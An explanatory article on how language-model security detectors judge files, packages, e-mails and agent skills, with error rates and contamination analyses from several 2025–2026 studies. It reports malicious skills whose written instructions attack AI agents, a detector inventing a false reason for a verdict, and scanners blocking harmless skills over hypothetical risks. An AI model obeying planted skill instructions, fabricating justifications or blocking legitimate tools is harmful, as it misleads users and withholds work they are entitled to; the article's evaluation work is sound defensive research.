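# Hallucinated, inconsistent and uncalibrated verdicts from language-model security detectors

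## What language-model detectors do and how their verdicts are scored

A language-model security detector is a program that uses a large language model to check whether an artifact is malicious. The artifact may be a program file, an e-mail, a software package, an add-on for an AI agent or an alert from a company's monitoring tools. The model outputs a verdict, usually benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown, and normally a written explanation.

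Older detectors include antivirus engines, which compare a file with signatures (patterns from known malware), and machine-learning detectors, which compute a score from features such as file size and the functions a program calls. Both are fast, but neither gives an analyst much explanation for its verdict. A language model can summarise unfamiliar code in plain English, which is a large part of its appeal to security companies. But it can also explain a wrong verdict fluently or invent a reason for a correct one. Most published tests used models older or smaller than the strongest ones of December 2026, so an accuracy figure means little without the model's name.

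### From upload to verdict

When someone uploads a Windows program that no antivirus engine recognises, other tools first turn it into text for the language model, which does not run the program. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) describes this process in a research system for Windows and Linux programs. A parser extracts the headers (which describe the file's layout), the imported functions (operating-system services the program can call), the readable strings and any digital signature. It also picks out web addresses, registry paths and commands. If a program imports functions for opening another process, writing to its memory and starting a thread there, it could use them to inject code into that process, which is suspicious, but it might also be a debugger.

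A decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code from machine code, can add the bodies of selected functions, and all of this text goes into a prompt. Choi's prompt marks text from the file as untrusted data, cautions against treating a single function or string as proof, and permits "unknown" when the evidence is thin. The model returns a structured record with a label, a confidence and a short justification. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took a median of 11.8 seconds and about 6,500 input tokens (words and word fragments) per file.

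The model cannot use information that the tools leave out. Malware authors often pack a program, which means compressing or encrypting it so that the real code appears only at run time. This hides much of the content from the parser. Models can also fail when a file produces too much text. In Choi's test, eleven malicious files produced between 2.9 and 25.2 megabytes of text each, and none of the six models returned a usable verdict on any of them.

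VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service, runs a pipeline of this kind called Code Insight. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes the version for Apple programs. Fully decompiled code is often too long for even the largest models, so the pipeline keeps the entry points, key imports and exports, relevant strings and summaries of selected functions, and sends them to Gemini in a single call. On 18 October 2025, Code Insight labelled 164 of 9,981 new Apple binaries malicious, while more than 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67. Manual analysis confirmed that some of the extra detections were real malware that every engine had missed, but many of the others were adware, licence-key generators and game cheats.

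In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a prototype in which the model investigates software by repeatedly calling decompilers and other tools, summarising functions one by one and logging each result in a "chain of evidence". A separate validator then compares the claims in the final report with that log. Microsoft planned to use the system in its Defender security suite as "Binary Analyzer", and its project page, *Project Ire*, still describes that release as upcoming.

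### E-mails, packages, skills and alerts

Other artifacts need different extraction tools, but the rest of the process is the same. Code Insight also handles packages from NPM, the main registry of JavaScript libraries. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent handles e-mails that employees have reported as phishing, along with some cloud and identity alerts. It closes alerts it classifies as false, leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the threat as real, and records an explanation in both cases.

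In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, the model may also choose which evidence to examine. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents that start from one alert, search the surrounding logs and then dismiss or escalate the alert. A poorly chosen search can lead to a wrong verdict even before the model begins to assess the evidence.

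The newest case is agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that teach an AI agent a task. Public hubs let anyone publish one. According to the agent project OpenClaw, its hub ClawHub automatically approves skills that Code Insight rates benign, adds a warning to those rated suspicious and blocks downloads of those rated malicious. By June 2026 ClawHub had added a further step, in which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 weighs the results of three scanners and issues a final verdict. Those scanners rarely flag the same skills. Of 67,453 skills, OpenClaw found only 468 that all three had flagged, while 81.9% of the positive findings came from one scanner alone. OpenClaw's explanation is that each scanner looks for a different kind of risk. That is plausible, but the overlap would also be low if some of the scanners were often wrong.

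### Three ways to read a verdict from a model

The simplest way to get a verdict from a language model is to have it write one. The model generates both a label and a confidence level as text. For instance, a ClawHub (2026) scan record from 3 March shows gpt-5-mini labelling a skill benign with "high" confidence. Nothing in this procedure makes "high" correspond to any particular accuracy rate.

Generated text also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts.

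A second method skips the writing. Before a model emits a token, it computes a probability for every token it could emit. The detector asks whether the program is malware, demands a one-word answer, and reads off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

P(malicious) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Computing it involves no random draw, and an operator can set the alarm threshold anywhere on the scale. The score is still only the model's estimate, which has not been tested for accuracy.

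A trained readout is a small classifier added to the language model and fitted to files whose true labels are known. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) built two kinds in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*. The first learns how to weigh the model's answers to 32 narrow questions, such as whether the program injects code into another process or encrypts files. The second is trained directly on the model's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the network.

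The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance. With a single verdict question, 13 models scored between 0.40 and 0.86. CLM-8B, which outputs probabilities for permitted answers and writes no text, scored 0.72 with the single question, 0.98 with the 32 weighted answers and 0.99 with the trained embedding. So the text and the model's representation of it contained far more information than the single question extracted.

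A simple classifier fitted to the extracted facts, with no language model, also reached 0.99, so training on labelled files accounts for much of the result. Hand-set weights do not give the same benefit. When Choi had six models list suspicious behaviours and scored those lists with a fixed formula, accuracy was 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points lower than when the models generated the label directly. A trained readout can also perform worse on files unlike those it learned from. The best combined readout that Basciano and colleagues built for CLM-8B caught 93.5% of the malware in the main test, but 54.8% in an older collection from another source at the same threshold.

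The weak single-question scores don't show that direct verdicts are hopeless. They came from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Choi's models had at least 20 billion where their names give a size, and their direct verdicts were 85.9% to 96.2% accurate. Choi's test set was also easier to guess. A classifier given only the processor type a Windows program was built for reached 86.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign files). Basciano and colleagues had removed such cues.

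### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Choi's counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Windows programs show how the standard measures work. Here, a verdict of "suspicious" or "malicious" counts as a flag, and a failed request counts as no flag.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 malicious programs | 298 true positives | 2 false negatives |
| 297 benign programs | 55 false positives | 242 true negatives |

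The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of malicious programs that the detector flags (298 of 300, or 99.3%). The false positive rate is the share of benign programs that it flags (55 of 297, or 18.5%). Precision is the share of flagged programs that are malicious (298 of 353, or 84.4%). F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.91.

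Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all incoming artifacts that are malicious. In this test it was about half. Now put the same detector in front of 10,000 programs of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99 of them and raises about 1,830 false alarms, so precision drops to 5%, although nothing about the detector has changed. Qwen3.5-397B, which flagged 290 of the malicious programs and one benign one, would manage about 74% on the same stream. (One false alarm in 297 is a thin basis for a rate, and the true figure could be several times higher.)

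Test sets tend to contain a much larger share of malicious items than a stream like that. Attacks made up 225 (18%) of the 1,247 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used. Microsoft tested Project Ire on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems could not classify, and reported a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.26 and a false positive rate of 4%. Those figures imply that somewhat more than half of the files were malicious. If 1% of the files were malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 6%.

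F1 scores can also be close when false positive rates differ widely. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran six skill scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. One of them, skill-vetter, had an F1 of 0.94 with the model Qwen3.6 and 0.88 with GPT-5.4, but its false positive rate was 6.3% with Qwen3.6 and 30.8% with GPT-5.4.

Recall depends on which verdicts count as flags. On Choi's Windows files, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a recall of 85.0% if both "suspicious" and "malicious" count, and 66.7% if only "malicious" does.

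### Four faults that can occur separately

The simplest fault is a wrong verdict. Yang and colleagues describe a skill called clawcall, which makes phone calls on a user's behalf. A detector blocked it for sending its access key to the ClawCall service, even though that service had issued the key and sending it back is ordinary authentication.

A verdict can also change from run to run. Choi ran Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times on each of 30 Windows programs, at a temperature of only 0.1. The label was the same in all ten runs for 19 programs. For nine programs, some runs raised an alert and others did not.

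A fabrication, or invented reason, is a statement that the artifact contains something it does not. For example, Project Ire correctly identified a tool for disabling antivirus software as malicious but misread one of the program's functions as a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported.

The last fault is poor calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. When Basciano and colleagues asked CLM-8B the single verdict question, its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 37 percentage points on average.

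Any of these can appear without the others. Project Ire gave the right verdict on the antivirus killer but a wrong reason for it. Code Insight accurately described a component of Hopper, a legitimate decompiler, as a program that keeps a connection open and accepts commands, but then wrongly called it malicious. The component was an MCP server, which lets AI models use other software, not a channel for controlling an infected machine. Quintero and colleagues attribute the error to missing context, since Code Insight examines each file in isolation.

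A detector can give consistent answers and still be inaccurate. CLM-8B gave identical answers on all 1,831 files that Basciano and colleagues resubmitted in new sessions, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not change its verdicts. Yet its single-question verdict caught only 8.8% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

A detector can also be well calibrated without being able to tell malicious files from benign ones. For example, one that answers "50%" for every file in a half-malicious collection is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help identify the malicious files. Basciano and colleagues rescaled CLM-8B's single-question probabilities on held-out files, which reduced the average calibration gap from 37 points to about 5. The detector still could not separate the two classes well enough to find any group of files it could classify with a 1% error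 rate.

A detector's label can vary between runs without changing whether it raises an alert. Over ten runs on 29 Linux programs, GLM-5.2 changed its exact label for five programs, but its decision on whether to raise an alert stayed the same for all 29.

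## Which harmless artifacts they flag and which malicious ones they pass

Yang and colleagues collected published reports from NVIDIA's scanner skillspector on 84,560 ClawHub skills. Skillspector listed at least one problem for 91.4% of the skills and advised users not to install 45.8% of them. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, another scanner on the hub, reported a high-risk finding for 28.0% of the skills it had scanned.

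Nobody knows how many skills on ClawHub are malicious. An earlier survey that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, or 0.16%. If ClawHub is similar to the surveyed skills, and the survey missed nine malicious skills for each one it found, at least 96% of the "do not install" advice would still apply to skills that are not malicious. Some of those skills may be insecure or badly written, which is a reason for caution, but their users see the same advice as users of a skill that steals passwords.

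### Error rates of six skill scanners

Yang and colleagues measured error rates using skills from seven datasets, two of real skills from public hubs and five of skills that researchers had built for testing. To get trustworthy labels, they rechecked the real skills by hand. One dataset, MalWild, listed 157 skills as malicious, but they could confirm only 95. They relabelled 34 as benign and dropped the other 28, which were risky or suspicious but showed no clear malicious intent.

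Two of the six scanners, ClawHub's moderation engine (ClawHub-Mod) and skillscan-security, use only fixed rules. Skillspector and Cisco's skill-scanner can add a language model to their rules. AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter are agents that open and read the files themselves. The researchers ran the last four with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. Each table cell gives the share of malicious skills the scanner missed, then the share of benign skills it blocked.

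| Scanner | Rules only | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | 92.6% / 0% | – | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 14.9% / 50.4% | – | – | – |
| skill-scanner | 63.9% / 12.0% | 4.9% / 17.8% | 5.9% / 17.6% | 11.9% / 16.6% |
| skillspector | 48.0% / 17.3% | 31.3% / 7.0% | 14.2% / 10.3% | 5.8% / 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 12.5% / 13.6% | 20.2% / 7.3% | 13.9% / 8.5% |
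| skill-vetter | – | 7.0% / 6.3% | 7.6% / 7.1% | 5.4% / 30.8% |

Adding a language model helps, especially when the attack consists of written instructions rather than code. In OASB, a dataset of such attacks, skill-scanner's rules caught 7.5% of the malicious skills on their own and 96.8% with Qwen3.6. But even the combination with the highest F1, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, missed 62 malicious skills and blocked 37 benign ones.

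No model was best in every scanner. Replacing Qwen3.6 with GPT-5.4 cut skillspector's miss rate from 31.3% to 5.8% but tripled its false positives. The same change in skill-scanner more than doubled the misses and barely affected the false positives. This is partly because the scanners use the model differently. Skill-scanner lets the model add findings but not remove any that the rules produced, so the model cannot lower the false positive rate. Skillspector has the model review every finding and discard those it cannot confirm, so the model can raise or lower the rate.

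Some results on real skills were also much worse than the pooled rates. On MalWild, AI-Infra-Guard caught 72.6% of the malicious skills with Qwen3.6 but only 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4. These figures come from one run per configuration, and individual verdicts often change between runs.

### Why harmless skills look malicious

Yang and colleagues read up to three findings behind each false alarm, 2,790 findings in all. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials, configuration files or other local data. Nearly half of this group were normal exchanges with a service, as in the false alarm about the phone-call skill clawcall. Another 39% of the group were local housekeeping, such as a skill reading its own settings.

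Password-stealing malware and an ordinary calendar tool may both read a credential. They differ in whose credential it is, whether the user agreed, and where the data goes next. The scanners often flagged the access without determining any of these things. Rule-based detection alone doesn't explain the pattern, because credential and local-data access was still the largest group of findings (32%) from configurations that used a language model.

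A further 19% of the findings concerned code that an attacker might exploit, such as shell commands and database queries. In just over half of these, the inputs came from the user or from local files. In most of the rest, the scanner had misread the text, for instance by treating a documentation example as code that would run. Only 1% involved input that an attacker could control. Even those were vulnerabilities that an outsider could use, which are not evidence that the skill's author intended harm.

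The scanners also mistook other insecure practices for malicious ones, flagging skills for missing permission declarations and for dependencies without a fixed version. Skillspector flagged the official installation command of SDKMAN, a tool for managing software development kits, because someone could compromise the download source. When using GPT-5.4, it also flagged a trading skill for lacking risk warnings.

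Scanners sometimes flag a skill because they couldn't inspect all of it. Skill-vetter raised concerns when a skill's code was missing or unreadable, and skill-scanner has a rule that treats incomplete inspection as a high-severity problem. Yang and colleagues argue that a scanner should report such gaps as uncertainty, since an unread file may be harmless.

### Threats that scanners recognised and let through

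The scanners that relied on rules mostly missed malicious skills because no rule matched the attack. With a language model, the usual failure came later. In 64% to 90% of the misses, depending on the scanner, it had already identified the malicious code or instruction and then failed to block the skill. (The researchers counted each model separately, so one skill can appear several times in these figures.)

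Skill-vetter recognised the attack in 151 of the 177 malicious skills it passed. In 92 of those cases, it dismissed malicious instructions because the skill contained no executable code to carry them out. But an AI agent follows a skill's instructions, so the instructions can be the attack, even if a lack of code might be a fair reason to clear a text file on an ordinary computer. In another 19 cases, skill-vetter told users to install the skill only after fixing the problem, but didn't block the unfixed version on offer.

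AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a relevant finding in 324 of its 412 misses. It classified 120 of them as out of scope, including instructions that biased company valuations, which it treated as a compliance matter. In 29 cases, the finding disappeared from the final report without explanation. Some of the out-of-scope cases reflect disagreement about what counts as "malicious". A skill that skews a valuation deceives its user but doesn't take over a computer or steal data, so a vulnerability scanner could reasonably exclude it.

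Skill-scanner gave other threats too low a severity grade, which accounts for 119 of its 200 misses. Raising the grades could make scanners reject many harmless skills. For example, skillscan-security's warning about undeclared network access appears on 48.3% of malicious skills but also on 29.3% of benign ones. In 39 of skill-scanner's misses, the skill's instructions exceeded the input limit and never reached the model.

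Yang and colleagues tested their diagnosis by adding two sets of instructions to skill-vetter's prompt. One told the model not to dismiss an attack for the reasons above, and the other told it to require evidence of malice in the skill itself, not hypothetical misuse. They tested the new prompt on fresh skills from MalSkillBench, one of the original sources. With GPT-5.4, average false alarms fell from 66 to 9 out of 150, while misses fell from 11 to 6 out of 150. So GPT-5.4 could tell most of the malicious skills from the harmless ones, and many of its original false alarms came from the standard it had applied. On a benchmark that had played no part in the diagnosis, the new prompt did not reduce Qwen3.6's misses, which went from 109 to 114 out of 154 malicious skills.

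### Python packages

Models also tend to flag too many harmless software packages. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on packages from PyPI, the main registry of Python libraries. Averaged over five prompting methods and up to three temperatures, F1 ranged from 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. In 51% of the configurations, precision was below 0.5, so most of the packages flagged were harmless. Recall was below 0.5 in only 1.6%.

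Ryan and colleagues say that the models flagged benign packages because they react to familiar syntax. Malware often downloads files, writes to disk and runs code during installation, but so do many legitimate packages. This explanation is plausible and resembles what happened with agent skills. However, the evidence for it is indirect, because it comes from a separate task in which models had to name the suspicious behaviours in packages that were all malicious.

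The test also used only a small part of its corpus. The researchers assembled 370 malicious and 3,700 benign packages, but querying all of them in every configuration would have cost too much. They sampled 10 malicious and 93 benign packages and showed the models one file from each. Missing one malicious package therefore lowers recall by ten percentage points. GPT-4.1 made no errors in most configurations, but zero false alarms on 93 files is still compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 3%.

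A detector's precision would be lower on PyPI than in the test by Ryan and colleagues, who estimate that PyPI has about 73 benign packages for every malicious one. A detector that caught all 10 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 10 benign ones would have a precision of 50% in the test, but about 11% at PyPI's ratio. The benign packages in the test were also short, between 20 and 260 lines, because the researchers wanted them to be similar in size to the malicious ones.

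### Windows behaviour reports

*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on reports from sandboxes, which are isolated machines that run a program and record its actions. The reports covered 500 malicious and 500 benign Windows programs. Gemini caught 481 of the malicious ones (96.2%), missed 16 and returned a "prohibited content" error on the other three. It also flagged 44 benign programs, a false positive rate of 8.8%.

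One of the benign programs had a valid digital signature, and no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it. Gemini called it malware partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which malware can do to redirect traffic. Saul and colleagues asked Gemini to write a rule, a short query that searches a report for this behaviour. They ran the rule on 7,006 benign programs, and it matched 158 (2.3%). Changing proxy settings is unusual, but many harmless programs do it. A model that reads one report at a time can't check how common a behaviour is among harmless programs.

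The researchers used the same check to build a detector. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples, and the researchers kept the 8,648 that passed several tests, including matching none of the 7,006 benign programs. They then grouped rules that described the same behaviour. The detector labels a new program benign if it matches no rule and malicious if it matches more than six groups. Gemini classifies the programs in between.

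Over the following year of samples, this detector had an average false positive rate of 0.24% and a recall of 93.6%. So the rules removed most of the false alarms and cost a few points of recall. (The malware dates from 2020 or earlier, so Gemini may have met some of it in training.)

A conventional classifier using only static features, such as file size and imported functions, had the same average recall and a lower false positive rate, 0.10%. The full Trident system, which takes a majority vote between that classifier, the rules and Gemini, reached 96.4% recall with a 0.03% false positive rate. So in this test, the language model was most useful as a source of checkable rules and as one vote among three.

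The malware that the rules missed tended to have very short behaviour reports. Some samples had probably detected the sandbox and stayed inactive, and others had crashed. A better prompt would not help detect these samples, because the evidence isn't in the report.

### Phishing sites and e-mails

Phishing detection results vary widely between models. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (Goldenits, König and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models that an organisation can run on its own hardware. Each model received the web address and at most 5% of the page's HTML for each of 500 phishing sites and 500 legitimate ones. The false positive rates below are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

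| Model | Phishing sites caught | Legitimate sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | about 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.4% | about 34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.0% | about 86% |
| Dolphin 3 8B | 50.6% | about 5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 34.5% | about 15% |

Gemma 3 4B has the highest recall in the table because it flagged nearly everything. Phi-3 14B missed about two thirds of the phishing sites, yet flagged one legitimate site in seven.

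The models also gave each site a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers tried counting any score of 5 or more as phishing. For Gemma 3 27B, this raised recall to 100% and the false positive rate from about 34% to about 62%. The model had often answered that a site was not phishing and then given it a 5. Its outputs were the same in both cases, so a large part of the error rate depended on whether the researchers used its verdict or its score.

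These were small models that saw little of each page, so the figures are weak evidence about stronger ones. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), a newer comparison of e-mail detectors, is also limited. It ran each model once on 1,500 labelled e-mails from a single public dataset. The models received a fixed set of metadata fields instead of the full messages, so the test could not measure how well they recognise a persuasive lie in the body of an e-mail.

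### When the evidence is there but the verdict is wrong

A wrong verdict could mean that the model missed the evidence, or that it found the evidence and weighed it badly. The skill scanners' logs show many cases of bad weighing. Basciano and colleagues obtained verdicts on Windows programs from the same models in three different ways, which offers a way to tell the two explanations apart.

Their test set had 4,703 malicious and 6,126 benign programs. The researchers had removed accidental clues from each program's text description, such as the compilation year, which had separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.83 in a pilot. Eleven of the models, including CLM-8B, were "decision models", which output only probabilities. The other two, Qwen3-8B and Foundation-Sec-8B, were ordinary language models, for which the researchers used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

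The researchers compared the single verdict question with the weighted answers to 32 questions and with the classifier on the embedding. Of these 32 questions, 28 were about malicious behaviours and four about signs of a harmless program.

Each alarm threshold was set to flag at most 1% of the benign files in a set separate from the test files. The false positive rates on the test files were slightly different.

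| Method | Malware caught | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLM-8B, one verdict question | 8.8% | 1.16% |
| CLM-8B, 32 questions | 57.9% | 1.19% |
| CLM-8B, classifier on the embedding | 90.9% | 1.11% |
| Qwen3-8B, 32 questions | 36.3% | 0.95% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, 32 questions | 64.2% | 1.58% |
| decider-4b (a decision model), 32 questions | 75.4% | 1.29% |
| Extracted facts, no language model | 88.2% | 1.91% |

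CLM-8B received the same description of each program in all three of its rows. Its direct verdict caught fewer than one in eleven malicious files, while a classifier using its embedding caught ten in eleven. The 32 questions raised the AUROC of all 13 models, and the embedding classifier raised it further for all ten models on which the researchers tried it.

The trained classifiers learned from labelled examples, and the last row shows how well labels work without any language model. Still, the gap between CLM-8B's three rows shows that a poor direct verdict doesn't prove the model missed the evidence.

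How the answers are combined also affects accuracy. Basciano and colleagues tried a fixed formula that treated each suspicious behaviour as independent evidence of malice. For all 13 models, it ranked files less accurately than a trained combination of the same answers. A fixed formula can't learn that one behaviour is common in harmless software unless another accompanies it. The skill scanners made a similar mistake with credentials, as did Gemini with proxy settings.

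Even the trained classifiers lose much of their advantage under a stricter limit on false positives. With only 0.1% of benign files flagged, the classifier trained on CLM-8B's embedding caught 46.6% of the malware, and combining it with the 32 answers raised that to 59.2%. Both figures are rough because 0.1% of the benign test files is only six programs.

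## How far memorized public samples inflate measured accuracy

Much of the malware in these tests is old and public. Basciano et al. and Saul et al. both used BODMAS, a labelled collection of Windows malware from 2019 and 2020, years older than the models they tested. A model could therefore classify a sample correctly because its training data contained the answer. This contamination matters because a security team mostly needs a detector for malware that nobody has written about yet.

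A model could encounter a sample's label during training in several ways. Security companies publish reports that list a file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) next to the name of its malware family. The same report may quote a distinctive string from the file, such as the address of a control server. The training data may also include the dataset's own labels. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) distinguishes exposure to the test inputs alone from exposure to the inputs together with their answers. Code without a label doesn't tell a model that a program is malicious. The survey also cites work suggesting that a model can memorize test data without its score improving.

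Sometimes the prompt contains the answer. The dataset in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (Chawla and Prasad, 2026) includes a file named Backdoor.Win32.Prorat.szb_2874.exe, so a prompt with the file name in it would reveal the label. To prevent such leaks, Saul and colleagues removed VirusTotal's verdicts, tags and technique labels from their sandbox reports.

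An old test set can also make a detector look better than it is even if no model has memorized any of it. The set may contain many copies of one program, or its malicious and benign files may differ in some accidental way. Malware also changes over time, so a detector developed on old samples may do worse on new ones.

### Copies of the same program

In *Beyond Raw Bytes*, Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026) compared the code of 1.9 million malware files from SOREL-20M, another public collection. They found only 720,000 distinct programs, four of which accounted for 10% of the files. The copies have the same executable code but can differ elsewhere, so a check for identical files can miss them. Among benign files from the Assemblage collection, 95% had no copies.

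If copies end up in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well by recognising them. To measure the effect, the researchers trained a neural network on raw program bytes, once with the copies and once without.

| Task | Measure | With copies | Without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign | Accuracy | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Malware family | Correlation with true family | 0.790 | 0.600 |
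| List of behaviours | Overlap with true list | 0.678 | 0.322 |

The paper's headline inflation of up to 35.6 points comes from the last row. Accuracy at telling malicious files from benign ones fell by only 0.6 points, though this raised the number of errors by about a quarter. So near-copies seem to inflate accuracy much more for naming a family or describing its behaviour than for the basic verdict, at least for this network.

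A language model that gives direct verdicts isn't fitted to part of the dataset, so duplicate programs can't leak from a training split into the test split, but they still distort the result. If one program appears thousands of times, a single correct or incorrect judgement counts thousands of times, and the test has far fewer independent cases than its size suggests.

Basciano and colleagues kept one file for each distinct body of executable code, which cut BODMAS by 79.8%, from 57,293 files to 11,562. They also never split versions of the same benign program between the training and test data. Deduplicating the dataset can't rule out contamination, because a public report may still describe the one copy that remains.

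### Accidental differences between the classes

Researchers usually get malicious and benign files from different places. In the pilot by Basciano and colleagues, the malware came from BODMAS, while the benign files came from sources such as software packages and a Windows 10 installation image. The name of the compiler toolchain separated the two classes almost as well as the compilation year did, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80 against 0.83, although neither indicates what a program does.

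The researchers removed both details from the models' input descriptions, along with hashes and file names. They also matched the benign files to the malware by file type and by whether the program was 32-bit or 64-bit. Putting the raw details back raised the AUROC of the classifier trained on CLM-8B's embedding by only 0.0012.

The AUROC of CLM-8B's direct verdict rose by 0.097 when the researchers added fields that an attacker can write, which they normally left out. A direct verdict can thus benefit from dataset shortcuts that make almost no difference to a trained readout.

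Network intrusion datasets have similar problems. *ST-GAT* (2026), an intrusion detection study, notes that the widely used KDD Cup 1999 and NSL-KDD datasets have redundant records and unrealistic proportions of attack traffic. The newer CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 has labelling errors and artefacts from the program that extracted features from its traffic. A detector could learn those artefacts even if it had never seen the dataset before.

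A simple check for a shortcut is to train a small classifier on the suspect detail alone, as Basciano and colleagues did with the compilation year. The check only catches shortcuts that someone thinks to test.

### Samples newer than the model

A more direct test of contamination uses malware that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model can't have memorized those files. But if it does worse on them, the cause could also be a change in the malware or in the benign files used for comparison.

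Chawla and Prasad's results are hard to interpret for this reason. They decompiled Windows programs and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the resulting code was malware. Its accuracy was 80.1% on files collected in 2017 and 64.2% on files from 2025, but the counts behind those figures complicate the comparison.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2017 files | 2025 files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 264 of 355 (74.4%) | 71 of 120 (59.2%) |
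| Benign files flagged | 52 of 364 (14.3%) | 4 of 28 (14.3%) |
| Malicious share of the test set | 49% | 81% |
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 64.2% |

The false positive rate didn't change, though 28 benign files are too few to measure it well. Recall fell by 15 points. Accuracy fell by 16 points, partly because the 2025 set contained a much larger share of malware and Gemini is worse at catching malware than at clearing benign files. If the share of malware had stayed at its 2017 level, the 2025 error rates would have given an accuracy of about 72.6%, a drop of 7.5 points.

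Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop in recall, but memorization isn't the only other possible cause. The 2017 malware was all backdoors, while the 2025 malware came from 49 families and included many password stealers. Chawla and Prasad also deliberately chose difficult benign files for the newer set, taking system drivers and low-level utilities whose code resembles malware. They did not compare the dates of the 2025 files with Gemini's training cutoff.

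They also tested XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, which they had trained on 2017 files. Its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 74.3%, and XGBoost has no pretraining in which to memorize vendor reports. (The paper's counts for XGBoost match its reported accuracy only if two columns are swapped. In that case, it wrongly flagged 24 of the 28 benign files, so most of its errors came from the unusual choice of benign programs.)

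Two other results from the same study count against memorization as the main explanation. The 2017 files come from the dataset of a 2018 textbook, so their labels had been available for years, yet Llama 3.3 70B, Codestral and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were only 48% to 62% accurate on them. When Chawla and Prasad fine-tuned Gemini on 200 of the 2017 files, its recall on the 2025 malware rose from 59% to 84%, while false alarms rose from four to six, so it evidently learned something from the old samples that applied to new ones.

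Real changes in malware can cause a drop this large even when no language model is involved. *MalGuard* (2025), a study of malicious Python packages, trained XGBoost on packages from 2021 and 2022 and found that its recall fell from 80.3% to 53.4% on newer malware. The study used equal numbers of malicious and benign packages from each year, so the drop wasn't caused by a changing class mix or outdated benign packages.

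Saul and colleagues ran the cleanest of these tests on malware. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training data ends in January 2025, wrote detection rules from 4,307 samples first seen in 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of another 589 samples from that year. Gemini 3 Pro's rules, written in the same way, had caught 94.2% of the older samples in BODMAS. The small difference suggests that memory of the older samples did little to raise accuracy.

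However, this evidence is about rules, and Gemini's direct verdicts could depend more on memory. The two tests also differed in ways that could offset each other. The BODMAS rules had to catch malware that appeared up to a year after the samples the rules came from, while the gap in the 2026 test was at most a few months. But the researchers spread the 2026 samples across 520 malware families, which probably made them more varied.

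They had no new benign files either, because the public source they used distributes only malware. The test therefore measured recall on new samples but not false positives. If a model flagged all recent software more often, benign or malicious, for instance because it contains unfamiliar library names, its score on this test would improve.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a test of Python packages, includes benign controls of similar age. Its "latest packages" set combines 1,097 malicious packages with 1,001 benign ones sampled from recent uploads. The researchers collected them through July 2024 and gave 1 June 2024 as the training cutoff for GPT-4.1, the model they used. Collection therefore ended at most two months after the cutoff, and a package collected in July may have been published well before June.

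Even a sample from long after the cutoff can belong to a family that the model's training data describes. Whether this should count as contamination is debatable, because knowing how a family behaves, unlike knowing the hash of one old file, is useful against new variants.

### Hiding names and testing recall

Another approach is to keep the old samples but hide anything that could identify them. Basciano and colleagues removed the quoted strings and section names (labels for the parts of a program file) from descriptions of SOREL-20M malware and benign programs. The AUROC of the classifier on CLM-8B's embedding fell only from 0.947 to 0.941. With only the strings, it was 0.65.

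Hiding these strings raised the share of malware caught at the fixed alarm threshold from 52.6% to 61.3%, and the false positive rate from 1.2% to 2.6%. If the classifier had been recognising malware by telltale names, it should have caught less. This is good evidence that the trained readout didn't depend on memorized strings, but weaker evidence about direct verdicts, because CLM-8B's direct verdict caught only about 4% of this malware with or without the strings. The descriptions also still contained imported functions and decompiled code, which a model could recognise.

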